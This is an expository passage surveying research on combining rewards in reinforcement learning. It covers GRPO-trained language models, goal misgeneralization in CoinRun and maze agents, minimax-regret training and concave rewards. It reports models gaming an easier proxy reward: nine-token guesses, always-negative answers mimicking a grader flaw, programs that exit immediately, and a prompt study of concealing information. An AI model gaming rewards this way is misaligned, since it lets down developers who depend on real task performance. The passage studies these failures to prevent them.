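Li and colleagues then trained language models on hard mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and another of 1 for an answer under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of new problems for which at least one of four answers is correct. Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, scored 0.634 after training on correctness alone. After training on the equally weighted sum, it scored 0.220, and its answers averaged nine tokens, just enough to state a guess in the required format. Each reward was capped at 1 per answer, but the model could still earn the easier length reward on any number of answers.

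The next table shows how often four trained versions of Qwen3-4B gave correct answers and how often they gave short ones. The last two columns give the average reward calculated from these rates under two sets of weights, with the weight on correctness listed first.

| Reward used in training | Correct | Short | Reward at 0.5 and 0.5 | Reward at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
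| Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 20.7% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 43.8% | 70.5% | 0.57 | 0.46 |

At equal weights, the model that guesses gets the highest reward, as expected from the argument about maximizing. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training also produced a model that guesses, but its reward was only 0.28 when 0.47 was possible. So the second collapse happened because training failed to maximize the reward, and the way GRPO erases small weights plausibly caused this failure.

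If correctness has between about 1.3 and 7.8 times the weight of brevity, the model in the last row gets the highest total reward of the four, and it produces a good deal of both features. With those weights, a perfect maximizer of the simple sum would not have chosen to guess.

Lowering the second weight helped in some cases. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding negative final answers as the second reward, which imitates a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so this reward nearly always conflicts with correctness. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B gave negative answers every time and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. With a weight of 0.1 on negative answers, it scored 0.616, close to the result for correctness alone. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B collapsed at every weight they tried from 0.1 to 0.5, though lower weights delayed the collapse.

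The switch point moves during training, which may be part of the reason. Qwen3-1.7B answered 7% of the problems correctly before training and 31% after training on correctness alone. For solving to earn more than the shortcut, correctness must have about 15 times the weight of the other reward at 7%, but only about 3 times at 31%. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore favor the shortcut at first and solving later, so the result could depend on which the model learns sooner. The starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B started at 5% and did not collapse at these weights.

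Collapse can also come late in training. With equal weights, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as accurate as its correctness-only counterpart for most of the run, then fell to 4% accuracy, while the counterpart reached 71%. Results on programming tasks were similar. When the second reward was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did, Qwen3-4B mostly wrote programs that exited immediately, and its pass@4 was 0.108 instead of 0.593.

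Li and colleagues also tried a KL penalty. A weak penalty did not prevent the collapse, and one a hundred times as strong kept the models close to their low starting accuracy. They reported no strengths in between.

### Giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct

Training on the smaller of the two rewards, so that an answer had to be both correct and short to earn anything, also failed with the brevity reward. Qwen3-4B again wrote nine-token answers, with a pass@4 of 0.219. About 20% of its answers earned the reward, but 33% of the answers from the model in the last row of the table would have earned it, so training had again missed a better policy. This is probably because long, correct solutions earned nothing, so the model wasn't rewarded for learning to reason until it could do so briefly.

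The model in the last row used a different reward,

g(1 + λp)/(1 + λ)

where g is 1 for a correct answer, p is 1 for a short one, and λ sets the size of the bonus for brevity. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.581 with this reward, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Li and colleagues prove that in their simple model, GRPO then always ends with solving, provided that λ and ρ are positive and η is below 1. Because g multiplies p, the reward is no longer linear in the two features, and a wrong guess gains nothing by being short.

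To use this method, the developers must know which reward should come first. Li and colleagues suggest training the model briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes its behavior least, measured by KL divergence per token. This test picked correctness in all their experiments, where the other reward changed the model at least 2.8 times as much. In their simple model, the test selects the reward whose best action was more common before training. It would therefore select the wrong reward if the language model already preferred the shortcut, and they warn that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

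### When one answer can earn both rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also trained models on rewards for correctness and length, but their models kept most of their accuracy. The length reward was 1 for any answer of up to 4,000 tokens. Training DeepSeek-R1-7B with GRPO and equal weights reduced the share of its answers over this limit from 85.6% to 2.1% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Its accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4% to 50.2%, but its average accuracy across five sets of problems was 68.0% before training and 68.3% after.

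In the same experiments, a smaller model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps. Its correctness dropped during those steps and then recovered.

It could recover because 4,000 tokens leave room for reasoning. Every answer below the limit gets the same length reward, and a 3,000-token solution is more likely to be correct than a bare guess, so the solution is better at any positive weights. The best policy is still a corner, but this corner has a lot of both features, like the robot's circuit that combined cleaning and logging. Theorem 1 does not cover this case because Li and colleagues' simple model has no action that reliably earns both rewards.

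Some of Li and colleagues' models found such answers under a much tighter limit of 128 tokens. Several Llama models learned to reason briefly and were correct 55% to 62% of the time, while others trained with the same limit wrote bare guesses and were correct 26% to 29% of the time. In both groups, at least 93% of the answers were short. Two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama were trained on the same summed reward with different algorithms. The one trained with ordinary GRPO settled on guesses, while the one trained with Dr. GRPO reasoned briefly and earned more reward.

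Liu and colleagues then varied the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tested a conditional version, in which only correct answers could earn the length reward. The table gives the AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B trained with GRPO.

| Weight on length | Over the limit, ordinary reward | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Over the limit, conditional reward | Accuracy, conditional reward |
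|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 29.2% | 53.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 38.3% | 55.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 43.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 51.2% | 56.8% |

With the ordinary reward, halving the weight on length barely changed the share of answers that were too long. At a weight of 0.25, the share roughly doubled but stayed far below the original 85.6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximizes the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

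A switch point for each problem would produce this pattern. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability q_s if it stays within the limit and q_l if it doesn't, and let w be the weight on length. Exceeding the limit earns more only if

q_l − q_s > w

At w = 1 this can never happen. At w = 0.5, the extra length must raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and at w = 0.25 by more than 25. Few problems are likely to gain that much. Each problem switches suddenly, but different problems switch at different weights, so the average can change gradually.

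With the conditional reward, exceeding the limit earns more if

q_l > (1 + w) q_s

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem within the limit and a 50% chance beyond it, and w is 1. Under the ordinary reward, the short answer earns 1.2 on average and the long one 0.5. Under the conditional reward, the short answer earns 0.4 and the long one still earns 0.5, so the long one is better. This fits the larger number of long answers in the table and their steady increase as the weight falls. Liu and colleagues did not measure these probabilities for individual problems, so the explanation is untested.

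The conditional reward, g + wgp, is the reward Li and colleagues used, apart from a constant factor. It helped both when the ordinary sum caused a collapse and when the sum only lowered accuracy by a few points.

### Does normalizing each reward help?

The spread of a reward also affects training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that GRPO follows most closely the reward that varies most among a model's answers. In large groups with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

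σ_i/σ

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Their squares, 4% and 96%, are the shares each reward would contribute if someone selected random plans with normally distributed features by their total score.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this in translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese, the readability score varied more than the accuracy score, and the model raised it by writing simple English instead of Japanese. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding them reduced this to 5.6%. A large penalty for writing in the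 wrong language reduced it to 1.2%, even with ordinary GRPO.

Liu and colleagues give another reason to normalize each reward separately. When a group has two answers and one earns nothing, ordinary GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. With separate normalization, its advantage is twice as large when it earns both. With the conditional length reward at full weight, separate normalization raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME accuracy from 53.3% to 57.7% and reduced the share of answers over the length limit from 29.2% to 12.3%. *Two is better than one* (2026) also reports that separate normalization kept a small model's accuracy near its peak, while accuracy under a simple sum peaked early and then declined.

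Separate normalization has done less well in other experiments. In Li and colleagues' tests, it did not prevent the collapse, and Qwen3-4B ended up with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.217. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that it can also amplify noise. Once a model has nearly mastered one reward, the remaining differences between answers' scores on that reward may be accidental, but normalization makes them as large as the differences in a reward the model is still learning. In their tool-use tests, separate normalization scored 33.8% against 32.6% for ordinary GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but 35.6% against 36.3% on one with 3 billion.

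Ordinary GRPO has a similar problem when a group's total rewards hardly differ. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in its updates is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards, if the noise and the other terms stay the same. Normalization can also move the point where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a diversity bonus that keeps two answers in use, and finds that dividing by the standard deviation shifts the balance between them by up to 0.19. Models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted balance.

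Removing the division does not reliably fix the problem either. Dr. GRPO collapsed on the brevity task with Qwen3-4B, and when Liu and colleagues removed the division in a tool-use task, the model never learned the required format.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from older translation data, and keeping those values fixed throughout training. The model again did not exploit the readability reward, which suggests that putting the rewards on a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing every group. Fixed values correct for differences in units, such as a log with ten points per room, without erasing a small weight whenever a group contains no correct answers. However, a reward's spread can differ from one kind of text to another, and Ichihara and colleagues found that this made learning unstable.

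## Agents trained while goal and proxy coincided

To test both the learning and maximizing halves of the argument, researchers have to train an agent while two features coincide and then separate the features. They can then see whether the agent values both, and whether it pursues only the one that brings more reward for the effort.

### A coin that always lay at the end

Langosco and colleagues ran their coin experiment in CoinRun, a video game that generates its levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. In training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so reaching the coin (the goal) and reaching the end (the proxy) always happened together.

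After the agent had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin much less often in the tests, and a larger share of such levels reduced misses further. Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained without such levels missed it somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have influenced its behavior slightly.

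### What ignoring the coin can show

The agent might have learned to value both the coin and the end of the level, and run to the end because that gives more reward. It might value only the end. Or it might have no learned reward and only a habit of moving right.

Split weights explain the behavior only if the agent has to choose. Suppose it receives w_g once for the coin and w_p once for the end, and the end is n steps farther away. Training discounted each later step by a factor of 0.999. If the coin ends the level in the tests too, the agent can have only one of the two, and it should take the coin when

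w_g > 0.999ⁿ w_p

With equal weights, the agent should take the coin because the coin is closer. When n is 100 and the weights sum to 1, it should ignore the coin if the coin's weight is below about 0.475. But if the level continued after the coin, the agent could take the coin and still reach the end. A 20-step detour would reduce the value of the end by only 2%, so a maximizer would skip the coin only if the coin's weight were less than about 2% of the end's.

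Two changes to the levels would help to separate the explanations, assuming that the coin ends the level.

| What the agent learned | The end is much farther away than the coin | The route to the end first leads left |
|---|---|---|
| To value both, but the end more | Switches to the coin at some distance | Goes left, then to the end |
| To value only the end | Never switches | Goes left, then to the end |
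| A habit of moving right | Never switches | Gets stuck |

The first change would need long levels, because with weights of 0.4 on the coin and 0.6 on the end, the agent should switch to the coin only when the end is more than 405 steps farther away than the coin.

Langosco and colleagues made a different change, allowing the agent to run through the wall at the end. Their agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably affect it across 950 images. An actor that maximized this estimate would have stopped at the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. So the actor and the critic did not share a single learned reward. The result is equally consistent with an actor that values moving right and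 one that does so out of habit.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization is meant to exclude mere habits. It compares how probable a path is for an agent seeking some target with how probable it is for a simple device. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, the device reacted only to the type of square in front of it. The method gave a 99.99% probability that paths to the wrong target were goal-directed, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. But each candidate reward in this test valued a single square, so the method could not have detected a split reward. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

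### Cheese or corner

The goal had more influence on behavior in a maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained networks to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese. They placed the cheese randomly within a region in the top-right corner, and varied the size of that region across networks from a single square to most of the maze. When tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze, networks trained on larger regions found it more often, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

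Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network trained with the cheese in a region of 5 by 5 squares in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They tested it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside this region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest, it headed for the corner or reached neither.

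In this case the training data did favor the goal. The cheese could be anywhere in the region, so a mouse that went straight to the corner square would often have earned nothing. A reward fitted to every square would put all its weight on the cheese. Being in the region was still useful because the cheese was always nearby. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar confusion of reward with value, in which an agent comes to pursue a state that was only a step toward reward.

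Langosco and colleagues saw a clearer case in a game where an agent needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so more keys nearly always meant more reward. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward.

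### Several drives, or one weak maximizer?

Mini and colleagues used three distances in each maze to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was many steps from the fork, far from it in a straight line, or far from the top-right corner. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. Some of them had predicted this from shard theory, the view that training produces a collection of drives that different situations activate.

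They also found that the network represented the cheese separately, with 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer tracking its position. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Subtracting one pattern of activity made the mouse largely ignore the cheese, while adding another drew it towards the corner. The two edits also worked when applied together.

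This evidence does not rule out a single reward. A network that computed w_g g + w_p p would also need separate parts to compute g and p, and an edit to either part could change its choice. Distance would also affect the choices of a maximizer that discounts later rewards. If that maximizer chose with some randomness, its probability of going to the cheese would vary smoothly with the distances. The trained network might therefore be a weak or short-sighted maximizer of one split reward.

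That explanation needs a much steeper discount than the one used in training. At 0.999 per step, making a journey 100 steps longer reduces its value by only about 10%. Unless the weights on cheese and corner were within about 10% of each other, a maximizer would make the same choice in nearly every maze. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning trades performance against simplicity in stages and does not necessarily produce optimal agents, which gives some reason to expect imperfect maximizers.

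Even a short-sighted maximizer should take into account the lengths of the routes to both the cheese and the corner, and choose the cheese more often when the route to the corner is longer. But the number of steps from the fork to the corner, used alone, predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing the cheese. An earlier blog post on the same network, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), found that the mouse chose the cheese more often when the fork was far from the corner in a straight line. A reader suggested that the mouse was saving effort. In the later analysis, this effect changed sign depending on which other distances were included, so it is weak evidence that the mouse took the route to the corner into account.

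The effect of the distance between the cheese and the corner is the hardest result to explain with one fixed reward. This distance was also the most useful predictor. Removing it lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two distances lowered it by less than one percentage point. Turner and colleagues show a maze in which the mouse makes a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't go two squares for cheese farther away. If cheese always had the same value, its position would matter only because it changes the lengths of the routes.

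A single reward could still produce this pattern if cheese were worth more near the corner, but the reward would no longer be a fixed weight times a feature. The network might also have trouble processing cheese in unfamiliar places. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate a direction to move. These directions lead to the cheese when it is inside the training region, but often lead to the top right when it is outside. This is consistent with both a drive that only some situations activate and a failure to process the cheese.

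The evidence for the effect of straight-line distance from the fork is weaker than for the other two effects. An optimal mouse would generally care only about the number of steps to the cheese, so Mini and colleagues take this effect as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the drive. But across 13 networks trained on different regions, greater straight-line distance discouraged the mouse in nine, had no measured effect in three and encouraged it in one. More steps to the cheese discouraged the mouse in all 13.

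### Color and shape varied separately

Brown and Young separated features in many more combinations. They trained each agent to reach one object, such as a red cross, then gave it pairs of objects, such as a black cross and a red ring, and recorded which it reached first in 100 mazes. They did this for 276 pairs.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For 108 agents trained without other objects present, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs that Brown and Young had set aside. Their weighted-sum model also predicted choices better than a version that included interactions between features. These results support the part of the argument about learning, because the agents behaved as though training had divided the credit between color and shape.

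The model also predicts how a second round of training changes the weights. Training moves them by the smallest amount that gives the new object its full value. Suppose the full value is 1 and the agent learns color and shape equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. A red ring is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 each to red and ring. The agent ends up with a weight of 0.5 on cross and 0.25 on ring, although it trained on a ring most recently. With a black ring instead, ring would have gained 0.5. In Brown and Young's agents, too, a feature shared by both objects gained value, and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

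It is less clear whether the agents maximize this value. In the model, the probability of choosing an object rises smoothly with its advantage, so an agent that values crosses slightly more than red still sometimes goes to the red ring. Such mixed behavior could come from randomizing, but a perfect maximizer would also choose each object some of the time across 100 random mazes, because the distances vary. Each step cost 0.1 and the goal earned 1, so if a black cross is worth 0.6 and a red ring 0.4, a maximizer should go to the ring whenever it is more than two steps closer. Separating the mazes by distance would show whether each agent switches suddenly or gradually, but Brown and Young's main analysis does not do this.

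Shape tended to count for more than color in these agents, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line. It chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 tests. Which feature counts for more evidently depends on details such as the objects and the network. Brown and Young used one kind of network and trained each agent only once.

Evidence from language models is more indirect. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, conflicting objectives in a prompt. In one condition, concealing information protected a fictional character's gains but lowered the model's own score. Separately, the model's score shifted its preference about reporting by about 6 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while the character's gains shifted it by 1 and 3. When the objectives conflicted, the preference moved towards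 the model's score by about 5 and 8 points, close to the differences between the separate effects. Neither model switched completely to one objective, and the shifts are roughly what a weighted sum with a gradual choice would produce. But the comparison was exploratory and the stakes were not comparable. Because the objectives came from the prompt, it also does not test how training on correlated goals divides weight between them.

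### How many exceptions training needs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how often training must separate the goal from the proxy. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible result for the goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the goal. The share of levels that are distinguishing is α in training and a larger β in deployment.

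Their Theorem 1 assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, then some policy comes within ε of the best average reward in training, yet pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short on the goal. The proxy-seeking policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the policy loses 0.5 in each, its average reward falls by 0.005. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

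The cleaning robot shows why rare exceptions may also work slowly. Suppose a share α of its training examples show a dirty room that has been logged, scored 0, and the rest show a room both cleaned and logged, scored 1. Any positive α eventually brings the weights to 1 on cleaning and 0 on logging. With the same learning steps as before, both weights first rise to nearly 0.5, and the weight on logging then falls at a rate roughly proportional to α. The robot starts to clean when that weight drops below about 0.25. On average this takes about 70 examples if α is 10%, 700 if it is 1% and 7,000 if it is 0.1%.

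Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, agents in the corner and chest games reliably pursued the goal only once about 10% of levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Much longer training helped slightly in the dish game.

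They compared this with training on regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce it. A proxy-seeking agent has high regret in levels where the goal and proxy differ, so the adversary should show it more of those levels.

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward for the goal in deployment. This is easy to show if the policy can see which level it is in, because some policy then does as well as possible in every level, making the smallest worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment.

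In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate the regret. When 1% of levels in the corner game were distinguishing, every version of minimax-regret training led agents to the cheese, while ordinary training failed to. The strongest version edited levels to make similar ones and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It worked in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

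The same method did worse than ordinary training in the chest game when it estimated the best possible reward in a level instead of calculating it exactly. The estimate was the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely did well there by chance and the estimate stayed too low. This gave the adversary little incentive to choose those levels.

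When training contains no distinguishing levels, an adversary that only replays old levels can't help, but one that edits levels can if its edits separate goal from proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in every distinguishing level. For the cleaning robot, someone would have to give a dirty but logged room a score of 0. If the training software takes its scores from the log, it will give that room a 1, and more such rooms will only teach the robot to log.

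## Rewards with diminishing returns

The cleaning robot spends all its time logging because the hundredth log entry earns as much reward as the first. If the reward had diminishing returns, each extra unit of a feature would add less reward than the one before, and the robot might eventually have reason to stop logging and clean a room.

Mathematicians describe such rewards with concave functions. A function f is concave if

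f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y)

for all amounts x and y and every t between 0 and 1. On a graph, the curve never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. A linear function only just qualifies, because the two sides are always equal. The square root and the logarithm are strictly concave, so their slopes keep falling.

Suppose the reward is w_g f(g) + w_p f(p), and let f′ be the slope of f. Moving a little effort from cleaning to logging changes the reward, per unit of effort moved, by

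w_p f′(p)/c_p − w_g f′(g)/c_g

With a linear reward this difference never changed. Now each move lowers the return on logging and raises the return on cleaning. The robot should stop when

w_g f′(g)/c_g = w_p f′(p)/c_p

that is, when the last unit of effort earns the same in both jobs. The robot with rising costs stopped at a similar point. *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026), which applies the rule to a language model's limited memory, calls it a textbook condition from economics.

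Even with a concave reward, the robot may exhaust its budget before the marginal returns from writing and cleaning become equal. If f(x) = log(1 + x/100), the slope hardly changes over the first dozen units. With equal weights, the robot would have to write 200 entries before cleaning became worthwhile. It can only write 12, so it cleans nothing.

### How much cleaning comes back

Power functions show how the result depends on the amount of curvature. Let f(x) = xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1. At the best plan, each feature's marginal return w a xᵃ⁻¹/c has the same value, so the amount x is proportional to (w/c)ˢ, where

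s = 1/(1 − a)

The effort spent on a feature is c times the amount, so it is proportional to

wˢ c¹⁻ˢ

A logarithmic reward has slope 1/x, which gives the same formula with s = 1. The effort needed per room or entry then cancels out, and the robot divides its total effort in proportion to the weights. With equal weights, it spends 6 units on each job, cleaning two rooms and writing six entries, whereas a linear reward does not produce this even split.

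| Reward from each feature | Effort on cleaning, equal weights | Clean rooms, equal weights | Clean rooms, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Clean rooms, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 50% | 2 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 25% | 1 | 2.58 | 3.37 |
| a = 0.75 | 3.6% | 0.14 | 2.09 | 3.62 |
| a = 0.9 | 0.005% | 0.0002 | 0.78 | 3.93 |
| Linear (a = 1) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With the square root (a = 0.5), the robot cleans one room and writes nine entries. At a = 0.9, it cleans a five-thousandth of a room, which is too little to notice. The optimum is no longer exactly at the corner, because the slope of xᵃ is infinite at zero and a little cleaning therefore always gives more reward than none. If the robot can only clean whole rooms, it cleans none once a is above about 0.69.

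Concavity protects against bad weights, but it also gives designers less of what they want when their weights happen to be good. The designers here want only clean rooms, and at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the linear reward gets them all four, while the logarithm gets them 3.2.

The logarithm, unlike the other curves, protects against proxies that take little effort. If a log entry took only a hundredth of a unit of effort, a robot with equal weights and a logarithmic reward would write 600 entries and still clean two rooms. With the square root, it would clean about a hundredth of a room. Changing the units used to measure log entries also has no effect on the robot's behavior under the logarithmic reward, because log(10p) is log p plus a constant.

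Adding proxies to the reward still takes effort away from the goal. The robot that also earned reward for chimes spent its whole shift on them when the reward was linear. With a logarithmic reward, it spends 4 units on each of the three jobs and cleans 1.33 rooms. With a square-root reward, it cleans a quarter of a room. Even with a concave reward, a feature the designers left out gets no effort at any value of a.

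### Visiting both squares forever

The blog post *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can move between a left square, a centre square and a right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the true reward being 1 for each turn on the left, and 49.9% to it being 1 for each turn on the right. To maximize its expected reward, it should go left and stay there forever. The probabilities act as weights, and both squares take the same effort, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points determines where the robot stays.

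Armstrong then lets the rewards fall slowly. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth

1/(log n + 1)

The robot also discounts later rewards. For any discount factor below 1 and any positive probabilities, the best policy now visits both squares infinitely often. While the robot stays on the left square, the value of another turn there falls towards zero, but the value of the next turn on the right doesn't change. Eventually moving right is worth more than staying, and later the same is true of moving back to the left.

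However, the robot can visit a square infinitely often and still spend almost no time there. Suppose it could switch squares instantly, so that it always took the more valuable turn. At Armstrong's probabilities, the less likely square would get about 49% of the first million turns. At 60% and 40%, it would get about 0.7%. At 90% and 10%, it would get two turns, both after roughly 3,000 turns on the other square, and its third would come after about 1.5 million. The less likely square's share also keeps shrinking, because the total reward from n turns on a square is what Armstrong describes as almost linear in n. When the probabilities are unequal, the robot's behavior is therefore almost extreme.

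Armstrong argues more broadly that people fear the results of Goodhart's law partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns, even when they write down linear rewards. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. People who would accept a small loss of one thing for a small gain in another would usually refuse to make the same trade a million times over.

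This seems right for things that people really value. It doesn't explain what is wrong with twelve log entries in a dirty building, because the designers put no value on even the first entry. The weight is wrong there, and a curve with diminishing returns only limits the damage. Armstrong separately lists other concerns, including that the ideal reward may be missing from the candidates the robot considers.

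Armstrong recommends including diminishing returns explicitly in the learning process. A commenter on the post replies that the shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could cause a milder version of the original problem. The cleaning robot's training data would not help much, because cleaning and logging always occurred together. A learner could infer from the scores how quickly their combined reward levels off, but not which of the two is levelling off.

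The commenter also worries that if the robot averages over several possible curves, the ones that flatten most slowly will dominate. Suppose the weights are equal and the robot uses a square root curve for cleaning, but assigns equal probability to a square root and a straight line for logging. It then cleans 0.08 rooms instead of one when it maximizes the average.

Armstrong proposes renormalizing the candidate curves so that each equals 1 at the robot's maximum output. The robot then cleans 1.5 rooms, compared with two if it knew that both curves were square roots. That is a large improvement, but the designers have to know the robot's maximum output, which changes as the robot becomes more capable.

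### Steps, totals and averages

For an agent that acts over time, the effect of a concave function depends on what the designers apply it to. They could take the square root of what the robot produces in each step, of its totals for a shift, or of its average totals over many shifts. The table shows scores for four ways of spending a 12-step shift under each choice, with equal weights. The last three ways all average one room and nine entries per shift.

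| Behavior | Square root of each step's output | Square root of each shift's totals | Square root of average totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log at every step | 6 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Clean for 3 steps, log for 9 | 5.37 | 2 | 2 |
| Choose at random at each step, cleaning a quarter of the time | 5.37 | 1.97 | 2 |
| Choose one job at random for the whole shift, cleaning a quarter of the time | 5.37 | 1.55 | 2 |

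Taking the square root at each step only changes the fixed reward for each action, so some corner is still optimal and the robot logs all day. However, it can change which corner is best. The circuit of the building that yielded three rooms and eight entries per shift scored lower than logging under the linear reward, but it scores higher with the square root, 7.9 to 6.

Taking the square root of each shift's totals rewards doing both jobs within one shift. Choosing a single job at random is even worse than always logging, because each shift then contains only one feature. The reward for another entry depends on how many the robot has already written, which an ordinary reward can't express unless the state records that number. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. For discount factors of at least 0.5, two ordinary rewards that rank all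 possible histories the same way have totals that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So no ordinary reward can have a total equal to the logarithm or square root of another reward's total in every history.

The usual solution is to add the running totals to the state. After p entries, the reward for the next one can then be its weight times (√(p + 1) − √p). Without discounting, these rewards add up to the weight times the square root of the total, and an ordinary learning algorithm can maximize them. The best policy is still a corner, but of a larger polytope, and it includes both jobs.

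If the function applies to the averages, randomizing is as good as planning a mixture. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) cites a lemma that for any policy, even one that depends on its history, there is a randomized policy that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancies. The robot can therefore clean with probability one quarter at every step. But this objective is risky for designers who care about each shift, because it gives the maximum score even to a robot that does no cleaning in three quarters of its shifts. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns more generally that a policy optimized for infinitely many trials can do much worse over a few.

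No fixed reward for each action can reproduce this last objective, because it is not linear in the occupancies. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward can express an objective based on several expected totals only if some weighted sum of those totals ranks all policies as the objective does. They require the whole ranking to match because training rarely finds the best policy. Making one particular policy optimal is a much weaker requirement, which an ordinary reward can meet for any deterministic policy.

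Researchers therefore change the reward during training. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and another chooses its costs. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) estimates the current policy's occupancies and uses the slope of the objective at those occupancies as a temporary reward.

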